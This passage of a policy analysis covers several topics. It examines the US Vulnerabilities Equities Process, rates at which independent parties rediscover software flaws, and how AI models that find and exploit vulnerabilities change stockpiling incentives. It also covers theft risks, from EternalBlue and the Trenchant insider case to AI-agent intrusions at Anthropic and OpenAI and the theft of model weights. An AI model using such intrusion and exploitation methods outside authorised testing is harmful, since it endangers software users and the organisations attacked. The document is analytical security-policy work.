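Caulfield and colleagues hoped that a formal model would make decisions more consistent, but reliable numbers for it are hard to find. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who founded Luta Security, told Zetter that even software makers struggle to estimate the risk from a flaw. Microsoft may know how many customers use a program directly, but not how many other companies have built its code into medical devices or cash machines, and a government agency knows even less. Officials using a formula would at least have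 to write down their guesses, which someone could later compare with what happened.

### Why rival governments may both keep flaws

A government's choice also depends on what its rivals do. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) uses game theory to study states that can either attack with the flaws they find or help fix them.

This example is simpler than their models and uses invented numbers. Two rival states use the same software, and each finds a different flaw in it. A state that keeps its flaw gains 5 units of intelligence. A state that discloses its flaw gains 3 units of security, and so does its rival, because both can install the patch. The first number in each cell is the first state's total.

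| | Rival discloses | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **First state discloses** | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| **First state keeps** | 8, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each state gains 2 more units by keeping its flaw than by disclosing it, whatever its rival does. Both therefore keep their flaws and end up with 5 units each, although they would have had 6 each if both had disclosed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off.

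The result holds only if the intelligence value is more than the security gain to one state and less than the combined gain to both. With a security gain of 3, the value must be between 3 and 6. Below 3, each state would disclose out of self-interest. Above 6, the two states would do better if both kept their flaws, though the people and companies who use the software might not. The table excludes effects on those users and on the rest of the world.

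The example also assumes that the states act only once and never find the same flaw. Governments that deal with each other for years could reward restraint, but stockpiles are secret, so neither can easily tell whether the other has shown restraint. If both are likely to find the same flaws, keeping a flaw secret becomes less attractive, because the rival may use it first or report it to the software's maker.

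### What the government has revealed

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed about 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Makers had fixed some of the other 9% before the agency told them, and the agency kept the rest secret for national security reasons.

The agency gave the percentage but not the number of flaws, how serious they were or how long it had held them. It could have used a flaw for years and still counted it as disclosed. An agency that discloses 91 minor flaws and keeps nine that open most of the world's phones has a disclosure rate of 91%. The figure also excluded flaws that never went through the review.

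The government published its first official count years later, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws it had reconsidered from earlier years. At least a quarter of the disclosures therefore came after a delay. Moussouris interpreted this to mean that each time the board had reviewed those ten before, it must have decided that the risk had not grown enough to stop using them.

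The report does not give the number of flaws the government kept. The government would have kept about four if it disclosed 91% that year, or 39 if it disclosed half. Zetter cites a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which flaws from a private seller that supplied the government generally lasted seven years or more. By Little's law, if each flaw is kept for seven years, keeping four a year gives a stockpile of 28, and keeping 39 a year gives 273. The government's flaws may not last as long as the seller's, but the published figures are consistent with either stockpile size.

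The government also does not know how many of the 39 flaws software makers have fixed. A 2019 law requires the public report to include the number of disclosed flaws known to have been patched, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that the intelligence agencies do not collect this information. An agency may therefore disclose a useful flaw to protect the public and never check whether it was patched.

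### Criticism and the official replies

Secrecy has been the most persistent complaint. When the 2017 charter came out, Andi Wilson of the think tank New America welcomed the extra information. New America had long wanted to reform a "highly secretive process", according to *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017). An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 figures, told Zetter that the public still could not see how often the agencies disagreed, how often agencies that attack outvoted those that defend, or how many decisions were appealed.

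Daniel acknowledged in 2014 that too little openness erodes public trust in the government, but wrote that too much could make it impossible to collect intelligence. The risk to intelligence collection is a good reason to hide the details of a flaw still in use. It is a weaker reason to hide yearly totals, vote results or the average time the government keeps a flaw, since an adversary couldn't use these to work out which software to examine. The 2023 report, for example, gave a total without naming any products.

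The public also has no representative on the board. Civil liberties groups complained about this when the older policy came out in 2016. The Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security can speak for businesses and critical services, but they answer to the same president as the agencies that want to keep a flaw secret.

Little of the process is set in law. Congress requires the annual reports, and the classified version must include a count of flaws excluded from review. A president can change the rest, as long as the administration informs the congressional intelligence committees. In 2017 members of both parties proposed a bill, the PATCH Act, to give the board a legal basis, but Congress did not pass it. When Daniel defended the process in 2014, he described it as relying on judgement, with "no hard and fast rules". Flexible rules help officials deal with unusual cases, but they also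 make it easy for a new administration to change the policy.

After President Trump returned to office promising more offensive operations, Jason Healey warned that the White House could reverse the default. Healey, a Columbia University researcher who had worked on strategy for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Zetter that agencies would then keep flaws unless they had a reason to disclose them. Far more flaws would stay secret, even if the same ten departments followed the same steps and met the same deadlines.

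### The strain from AI

Healey and Daniel returned to the subject together in *After the Flood* (September 2026). They argue that the coming surge in AI-discovered flaws requires changes to how the United States keeps flaws for offensive operations. They recall that even the NSA's hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the maker.

The number of flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). In April alone, Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, according to a Microsoft presentation that ProPublica reporters described in an article republished by Techdirt. Those 231 bugs are about six times the number of flaws the government disclosed through the VEP in all of fiscal 2023.

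Microsoft's discoveries do not go to the board, but an agency with a similar model could find a comparable number of flaws. If agencies submitted 1,000 flaws a month, the secretariat would send out almost 50 every working day, and each department would have five days to decide whether to object to each one. Officials could group similar flaws or disclose most flaws automatically. That would be reasonable for minor bugs, but they would need a reliable way to identify the few that deserved debate.

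AI also changes the value of a kept flaw. Faster discovery could reduce the number of exploits available to governments, according to *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026). If software makers fix the flaws that agencies depend on, agencies have less reason to keep old ones, which may soon be worthless. But agencies may also guard their remaining flaws more closely or buy more from brokers, often under the agreements that exempt those flaws from review. The same exemption might apply if an AI company shared unpublished findings with an agency in confidence.

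*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) includes an abstract in which Melissa Hathaway, who led a cybersecurity policy review for President Obama, describes a growing tension between offence and defence as the United States and China develop AI that finds flaws. Hathaway calls for governments and software makers to coordinate large-scale repairs of flaws before adversaries can exploit them. For the VEP, this would mean spending more effort on what happens after a disclosure, which the government does not currently track.

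The yearly review is probably the most outdated part of the charter. If the board decided in January 2026 to keep a flaw because nobody else was likely to find it, it would not normally have to reconsider until January 2027. Mythos Preview and its rivals appeared between those dates. In the router example, a rise in the monthly risk from 2% to 6% cuts the best waiting time from seven months to two, so the board would need to reconsider the flaw long before the year ended.

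## Whether others will find the same flaws

An agency that keeps a flaw secret under the doctrine of "nobody but us", or NOBUS, is betting that no rival will find or use it. A flaw might qualify because rivals lack the skill to find it, or because they lack something they would need to use it, such as enormous computing power. Most programming mistakes can be exploited without such resources, so for them the doctrine depends on the empirical claim that rediscovery, where a second party independently finds a flaw that somebody already knows about, is rare.

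A company that has found thousands of flaws and not yet reported them depends on the same claim, even if it intends to report them all. The delay in reporting does users little harm if rediscovery is rare, but if it is common, attackers will find some of the flaws in the meantime.

### Sparse and dense flaws

Before anyone had measured rediscovery, security researchers argued about how many flaws there were to find. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla (2005) saw no clear sign that mature software was running out of them. If a program contains thousands of flaws, an attacker who loses one to a patch can use another.

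*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) cites two opposing views from 2014. Dan Geer, a security expert, thought flaws were sparse enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them. Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful, in which case two people searching the same program would seldom find the same one.

Suppose two rival teams each find 50 flaws in a program, and every flaw is equally easy to find. If the program has 100 flaws, the second team has a 50% chance of knowing any given flaw the first team found. If it has 10,000, the chance is 0.5%. Fixing the first team's 50 flaws would remove half of the program's flaws in the first case but only 0.5% in the second. Keeping flaws secret is therefore riskier, and disclosing them does more good, when a program has few flaws.

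Some flaws are harder to find than others. Ablon and Bogart point out that if two teams find few of the same flaws, it could mean that flaws are dense, or only that they are very hard to find. Either explanation would support keeping a flaw secret today, but the second stops being true when someone invents a better way to search.

In 2006, for example, researchers found that the rate of new discoveries in OpenBSD had fallen after years of audits, which suggested that the flaws were running out. Twenty years later, Claude Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old crash bug and several dozen other problems. The audits had probably removed only the flaws that people and fuzzers could find.

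### Two measurements from 2017

Ablon and Bogart, at the RAND Corporation, studied data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private research group they call BUSBY. They checked whether each underlying flaw had since become public, for instance through a patch or a mailing-list post. They then considered a holder who regularly reviews the stock and discards exploits whose flaws others have found and published. The median share discarded was 5.76% with a review every year and 0.87% with a review every 90 days. If the holder never discarded anything, about 40% of the stock was public by the end of the 14 years.

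They also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after the flaw's discovery. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. They could not reliably predict which exploits would last from the type of flaw, the platform, the kind of exploit or the availability of the source code. The sample was small, so they may have missed a real difference, but an agency that wants to keep only the flaws nobody else will find has little to guide it.

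These figures are inconsistent. If others found 5.76% of the remaining flaws every year, the average flaw would last about 17 years. An average of 6.9 years implies a yearly loss of 13% or 14%. Part of the gap arises because the yearly figure is a median across years and includes exploits of uncertain status, while the life expectancy uses only 127 exploits with good enough dates. Some flaws may also have disappeared for reasons other than rediscovery. Still, the 5.7% that Lbath and colleagues, among others, quote is probably near the low end of what the data support.

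*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used the bug records of four software projects. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if a different party also reported it, which in practice had to happen before the patch came out. It included only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, where it also included medium ones.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party |
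|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

Most rediscoveries happened quickly. Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, compared with less than 1% over a similar period in the RAND study. One flaw had 11 duplicate reports. The OpenSSL figure is almost certainly too low, because the project kept poor records. For example, two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one.

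The table shows corrected numbers. In the first version, from July 2017, Herr and colleagues reported higher rates and suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They then learned that Google's testing system had generated some of the Chrome duplicates. In October they lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox, and they dropped the estimate about the government because outsiders do not know what kinds of flaws it keeps.

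### Why the two studies disagree

The RAND study covered flaws that professionals chose because they could turn them into working exploits. The bug records cover a much wider range of severe flaws, including many that fuzzers find. Two people who run similar fuzzers on the same browser will often hit the same crash. Rewards also draw many researchers to a few popular products.

The studies also count different events. The bug-record study counts any second report of a flaw, while the RAND study requires someone to find BUSBY's flaw and make it public. Neither study can detect a finder who keeps quiet, which is the kind an intelligence agency worries about most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap between two secretive groups could be higher than their figure, because such groups use similar methods, or lower,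 because they stop looking once they have a few flaws in a given target.

The only direct evidence about software flaws held by a government is very thin. Herr and colleagues looked at five serious flaws in a set of stolen NSA tools and found that someone else had already discovered and used one of them. That is a rate of 20%, but the sample was small and not random.

The RAND sample probably better represents an agency's stockpile. An AI developer's collection is more like the bug records, since it contains a broad mix of flaws in popular software that many other people are also searching.

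### How a small monthly risk adds up

If others rediscover a constant share *r* of the remaining flaws in each period, then after *t* periods

*share rediscovered = 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ*

The table applies this to the RAND rate, the overall rate from the bug records (treated as yearly), and an invented rate of 10% a month.

| Rate of rediscovery | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 7 years | Time until half are rediscovered |
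|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 1.5% | 5.7% | 34% | 12 years |
| 12.7% a year | 3.3% | 12.7% | 61% | 5 years |
| 10% a month | 27% | 72% | Nearly all | 6.6 months |

At the RAND rate, an agency can use a flaw for seven years and still have about a two-in-three chance of being the only one that knows of it. At 10% a month, someone else would know of more than a quarter of a developer's flaws by the end of a 90-day disclosure window.

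A constant rate is a simplification, because people find the easy flaws first. In Chrome, a second party had reported 6.9% of flaws after one month but only 9.5% after three months. A flaw that has survived several years of searching is therefore likely to survive another year, provided the searchers do not change.

Lbath and colleagues studied severe flaws that had been in the code for at least ten years, in software where the age of the flaw is known. From July to October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many of these flaws per month as in 2025. The holder of an old flaw can now infer much less from its survival about how long it will stay secret.

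### Rediscovery with AI models

Anthropic said it set shorter disclosure deadlines partly because other people are increasingly finding the same flaws, and it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days. The company is in a good position to measure how often this happens because it can compare thousands of its own findings with other people's reports, but it did not publish a rate.

The best-known case is the PHP flaw that Calif and Wiz each found. Lbath and colleagues count three parties that reported it within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. They may have found it themselves or learned of it from a leak. A single case also cannot show how often different parties find the same flaw, and this one became well known partly because the secrecy failed.

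Some programmers have already stopped relying on secrecy. Linux maintainers now ask people who find a bug with a language model to treat the bug as public, according to Lbath and colleagues.

Many more people are also looking for flaws. Public vulnerability records from January to October 2026 credit 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never received one before. In the simple model above, doubling the number of teams that search a program roughly doubles the chance that one of them finds a given flaw.

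The overlap may increase further if companies use the same model, because it is likely to find many of the same flaws for each of them, whereas two people reading code by hand notice different things. Ablon and Bogart warned in 2017 that even deeply buried flaws could have a high rate of rediscovery if researchers shared their techniques.

Chance makes two teams less likely to find the same flaws, because a model does not find the same ones on every run. But a second team can also make many runs. If a flaw turns up on average once in a thousand runs, a team that makes a thousand runs, as Anthropic did on OpenBSD, has a 63% chance of finding it.

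Others can find some of the same flaws without a restricted model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many of the bugs that Mythos was finding. Aisle, a security firm that sells its own AI system, said in June that the system had beaten Mythos in several tests.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Access restrictions can keep outsiders from using the strongest models only until someone publishes an equivalent. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long that takes. It tested open and closed models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

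The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. It did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and about as well on the networks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's security skills similar to Opus 4.6's in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

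Both comparisons were with models that came before Mythos Preview. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

The next one, GLM-5.3, largely did. Z.ai announced it on 14 August, having trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. The company gave selected security partners access first and held back the model's parameters for two weeks while it worked on safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.

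Anthropic published its own comparison in September as *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. About four months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release, anyone with enough computing power could download and run a model that wrote exploits about as often.

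Other estimates of the lag are longer. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models matched closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks after about eight months. On real software, the lag was about 10 months for the first documented case of an open-weight model finding flaws unaided with mostly correct results, and about 14 months for one doing so with expert accuracy. They regard the last two figures as upper limits because people may have used the models this way earlier without publishing it.

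Outsiders catch up with a particular model, and with the flaws it can find, after a few months, but its developer stays ahead by moving on to the next model. By the time GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic had Mythos 5, and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Cyber followed in November.

### How restriction preserves the value of a store

People with similar models will find the same flaws, which makes a stockpile of them less valuable. When only a few people have such models, those flaws stay exclusive for longer and knowledge of them is worth more to those who have it.

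Suppose a developer finds 1,000 flaws on one day with a new model, reports none of them, and nobody patches any. As long as nobody else has a comparable model, others rediscover 0.5% of the remaining flaws each month, which is close to the RAND rate. Once comparable models are widely available, the rate rises to 10% a month.

| Developer's lead | Flaws only the developer knows after 6 months | After 12 months |
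|---|---|---|
| None | 531 | 282 |
| 4 months | 794 | 422 |
| 8 months | 970 | 630 |

Nobody has measured the 10% figure, so only the general pattern is informative. With an eight-month lead, the developer would have more than twice as many exclusive flaws after a year as it would with no lead.

Whether slow rediscovery is good for the public depends on what the developer does with the flaws it finds. If it reports them, slow rediscovery protects users because fewer attackers find the flaws before they are patched. This protection is a large part of the case for restricting access to the AI. But slow rediscovery also keeps exploits working if the developer or a government partner wants to use the flaws. Restricting access helps with both, and nothing in the technology limits it to protecting users.

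Restricting access to new models could revive the "nobody but us" argument for a while. An agency with early access to a new model could truthfully tell the VEP's review board that others were unlikely to find a flaw in the next few months. The argument would hold only until someone released an equivalent model, and the agency would have to guess when that would happen.

One objection is that software makers also get restricted access and can use it to find and fix flaws in their own products. This reduces the value of every stockpile of flaws, including those of foreign intelligence agencies. There is good evidence that this is happening. Lbath and colleagues report that in 2026 makers issued 2.8 times as many vulnerability records for their own software as before, while records from third parties rose to 1.6 times their previous level.

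The effect of restricting access to the strongest models depends on whether a software maker has access. If the maker has the newest model, a flaw in its product may not stay secret for long. A flaw is less likely to be rediscovered when the maker lacks access, and an outsider with the model has a larger advantage over that maker than before.

### Whether patching will use up the supply of exploits

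Matthew Green, a cryptographer and professor whose analysis Ofonagoro summarises, predicts that AI could shrink governments' supply of exploits. Police and intelligence agencies turned to hacking because encryption prevented them from reading messages in transit. But hacking a phone requires flaws that its maker has missed, and a maker that constantly searches with AI may miss fewer. If Green is right, a large stockpile would be a temporary problem.

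The way exploits work supports Green. Breaking into a well-defended phone often requires using several flaws in sequence, and fixing any one of them stops the exploit from working. If an exploit needs four flaws, and each has a 5% chance of being fixed in a given month, it has about a 19% chance of failing that month.

But makers would have to remove flaws much faster than programmers add them. Suppose programmers add 10 flaws to a program each month and its maker removes 2% of the existing ones. The total settles at 500, where the 2% removed equals the 10 added. If AI raises the removal rate to 10%, the total settles at 100, leaving an agency a fifth as many flaws to choose from. If programmers also use AI to write code faster and add 30 flaws a month, the total settles at 300.

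There is little sign so far that the supply of flaws is running out. The number of flaws made public each month rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October, and the share rated high or critical also rose. Lbath and colleagues note that predictions that the surge will end early assume that flaws are sparse. Months after Mozilla searched Firefox thoroughly with Mythos Preview and fixed many flaws, GPT-6 Cyber still found serious ones there, though some may have been in new code.

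Software makers have also not become noticeably faster at fixing flaws overall. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers. The median time from report to published fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. When finders send large batches of reports to outside maintainers, the maintainers fix between 5% and 26% of the reported flaws. A rediscovered flaw can therefore stay usable for months after the maker hears of it.

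The best evidence that software makers can reduce the supply of vulnerabilities comes from redesign. Google has been writing new Android code in languages that prevent most memory errors. These errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. AI could speed up this work, although Lbath and colleagues found that models had so far translated programs of only a few thousand lines into safer languages.

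Green's prediction is most plausible for phones and browsers, whose makers have money, strong models and automatic updates, and much less plausible for old routers and factory controllers. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it is in a product that nobody maintains any more, because it will never be patched. An agency could lose the ability to break into a suspect's new phone and still have many ways to break into a power station.

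Scarcity may also make the remaining exploits more valuable. Herr and colleagues expected that more rediscovery would shorten an exploit's useful life but might raise its price. An agency whose exploits kept failing would need a steady supply of new ones. The RAND group's exploits took a median of 22 days to write once someone had found the flaw, while Mythos Preview found a flaw and wrote the exploit overnight. If an agency can replace exploits that quickly, it would gain more from using each new model before the software's makers do than from keeping a large stockpile.

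## Theft and leaks from stores of vulnerabilities

A thief can take every secret in a store of vulnerabilities at once, whereas the holder loses them one at a time when others rediscover them. The thief can then publish them or sell them to buyers the holder would never have dealt with.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Server Message Block, which Windows computers use to share files over a network. The software mishandled certain malformed packets, so an attacker could send them to run commands remotely on the target machine. The NSA used the exploit for more than five years without telling Microsoft. emptywheel's *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to “Fish DOD with Dynamite”* (2017) quotes two former employees who spoke to The Washington Post, one of whom called the intelligence haul "unreal" while the other compared it to "fishing with dynamite".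 The US military also ran Windows, so anyone else who had the exploit during those years could have used it against the military.

Many people believe that Russia's government was behind the Shadow Brokers, the group that stole EternalBlue along with other NSA files. When the NSA learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. By the next morning, Microsoft could reassure customers that it had already fixed the flaws (Fortune, 2017).

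Four weeks later, on 12 May, criminals released WannaCry, a program that used a modified EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It infected computers in at least 150 countries. NotPetya, released in June, also used EternalBlue but destroyed data instead of holding it for ransom. A White House assessment put NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion.

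Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison is imperfect in two ways. The theft of an exploit is harder to notice, because copying it leaves the original in place. The NSA could also come close to disarming a stolen exploit by telling Microsoft about the flaw so that it could release a patch, but an army has no similar way to disarm a stolen missile.

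The case shows that even an agency with the NSA's resources can lose its exploits, so an estimate of the risk of keeping a flaw secret has to include theft as well as rediscovery. After a theft, the holder also no longer controls when the flaw is disclosed. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) argued that the agency disclosed the flaw only when it could no longer prevent its release. Microsoft and its customers then had to patch Windows machines worldwide before the thieves chose to publish. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw years earlier, most of those machines would have been patched long before 2017.

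The leak is weaker evidence about the damage that followed. WannaCry exploited a flaw that had been patched two months earlier, and it infected machines whose owners had not installed the patch. Every patch goes uninstalled on some machines, whoever reported the flaw, and a skilled attacker can work out an exploit from the patch alone. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, which work on patched machines too. The leak added a finished exploit of very high quality, which spared criminals the work of writing one.

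In International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, makes the fair point that the NSA warned Microsoft in time. But Goodin, in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, notes that the agency never told the public how serious the flaw was. Administrators might have installed the March patch sooner if they had known that a spy agency had lost control of its favourite tool.

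After a leak, people can also adapt the exploits to work on more systems. The Shadow Brokers had published three related NSA exploits along with EternalBlue. In early 2018, the security researcher Sean Dillon adapted those three to work on Windows versions going back to 2000, according to Privacy International's *Leaked NSA exploits work on all post-2000 Windows versions*.

### An insider at Trenchant

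Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris, sells exploits exclusively to the US government and its allies. It keeps its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. Peter Williams, an Australian who had once worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024. He copied code from the network to a portable hard drive, moved it to a personal computer and removed anything that linked it to him or the company.

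Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reconstructs the scheme from court documents. In April 2022 the executive, Williams, wrote to Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker, under the name "John Taylor" and agreed to sell a first exploit for about $240,000. A later contract promised $2 million for a single tool. Some contracts included further payments if he kept the exploit working after the sale.

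In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. The company opened an inquiry and had Williams oversee it. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. In June 2025, while the FBI was investigating, Williams sold another exploit for $500,000, and he met the agents days later. He confessed when they confronted him that summer.

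Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets and admitted stealing at least eight exploit components over three years. In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, his employer lost $35 million. His contracts promised him a little over $4 million, and he received at least $1.3 million.

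Less is known about what the buyers did with the tools. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury, Operation Zero resold them to "at least one unauthorized user". The Treasury did not identify that user. Williams kept selling even after he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians.

In March 2026, Google described Coruna, a toolkit for breaking into iPhones that may be linked to the Williams case. During 2025, Google had tracked its use by a customer of a surveillance company, then by a suspected Russian espionage group that attacked Ukrainian users, and then by criminals operating from China. Google could not say how the toolkit had spread but inferred an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits, according to its report, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Google’s Threat Intelligence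 Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit* (2026). Two former L3Harris employees told the news site TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* cautions that nobody has established how the toolkit leaked. It may have come from Williams, another insider or a customer.

EternalBlue's theft ended in a public release. The Trenchant tools passed from buyer to buyer for years, and their owner did not know for the first two and a half. A quiet sale like this is probably worse for users than a public release, because nobody tells the software's maker about the flaws.

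### What a thief could take from an AI developer

An AI developer has more kinds of things to lose than Trenchant did, and some losses are easier to repair than others.

| What the thief takes | What the thief can then do | How the developer can respond |
|---|---|---|
| The list of unpatched flaws | Attack after writing exploits | Report every flaw at once |
| Working exploits | Attack immediately | Report those flaws first |
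| Access to the model | Search for new flaws until someone notices | Cut off the account and check its records |
| The model's weights | Search indefinitely, with no safeguards | Help defenders search faster |

The weights are the model's parameters, which the makers of open-weight models publish.

If a list of AI-found flaws were stolen, many software makers, some of them volunteers, would have to write patches, whereas EternalBlue needed a patch from only one rich company, Microsoft. At their 2026 rate of about 100 patches a month, open-source maintainers would need more than three and a half years to clear the roughly 4,450 unpatched reports on Anthropic's dashboard. They would work faster in an emergency, and some of the reports are false alarms, but a thief would need only a few usable flaws in widely used programs.

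Stealing exploits as well as a list of vulnerabilities used to make a big difference, because experts took weeks to write them. It matters less now that a thief could give a detailed list to GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

Stolen access to the model is the easiest loss to recover from, because the model stays on the developer's machines and the developer can close the account. If the developer has kept records of the sessions, it can also see which flaws the intruder found and report them. It cannot get back stolen weights. *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, observed that restricting Mythos Preview had significantly increased the incentive to steal its weights. But stolen weights lose value over time. Someone who had stolen the Mythos weights on the day of the announcement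 would have gained only about four months over someone who waited for GLM-5.3.

Lists of vulnerabilities are also easier to steal than the models that find them. A description of a flaw fits in an email, while the weights of a large model take up so much storage that copying them out should be easier to detect. The lists are also spread across many organisations, since Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion and each can keep its own findings. Anthropic originally required participants to keep those findings confidential. It loosened the rule after critics said it left smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. More defenders can now learn of a flaw before attackers do, but there are also more copies that could be leaked or stolen.

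### Intrusions at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was testing under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. The agents got in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral said they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models.

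Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the intruders had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) adds that the systems held some business contacts and basic user account records. It also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

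The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for The Washington Post, thought that the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

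The reassurance about model weights covers a developer's most valuable asset but not its store of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's reported list of what stayed safe does not mention unpublished flaws, though nothing in either company's account suggests that Cathedral found any. Staff discuss their work on Slack, and one message about an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone to find it again, so a developer that guards its weights closely could still leak part of its bug list through a chat service.

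On 25 July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron, working with Claude, combined two critical flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to the researchers' description in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they reached an internal code repository before telling OpenAI about the flaws. The work took less than 72 hours.

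Both groups came forward, but a foreign intelligence service would not have, so the public record cannot show whether one has already done the same thing. An unnamed US official reportedly inferred that if such an inexperienced team could get in, China might soon be able to as well (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

### One large target or many small ones

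Governments can create the same problem when they gather reports to speed up repairs. Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities, opened in July 2026 and collects reports in a database at Carnegie Mellon University. "Increased centralization of unpatched vulnerabilities is a juicy target for adversaries," Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told Cybersecurity Dive. An attacker could break into one database instead of more than a thousand projects and companies.

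However, the thousand projects may be easier to break into. A report to a volunteer maintainer may sit in a personal mailbox with a reused password, while a central database can have full-time security staff.

Suppose 1,000 projects each hold reports of five unpatched flaws, and intruders break into 5% of the projects each year. Suppose also that a central database holding all 5,000 reports has a 2% chance of a break-in each year. These numbers are invented.

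| Where the reports are | Flaws stolen in an average year |
|---|---|
| Only with the projects | 250 |
| Only in the central database | 100 |
| In both | 345 |
| In both, but flaws get fixed twice as fast | About 170 |

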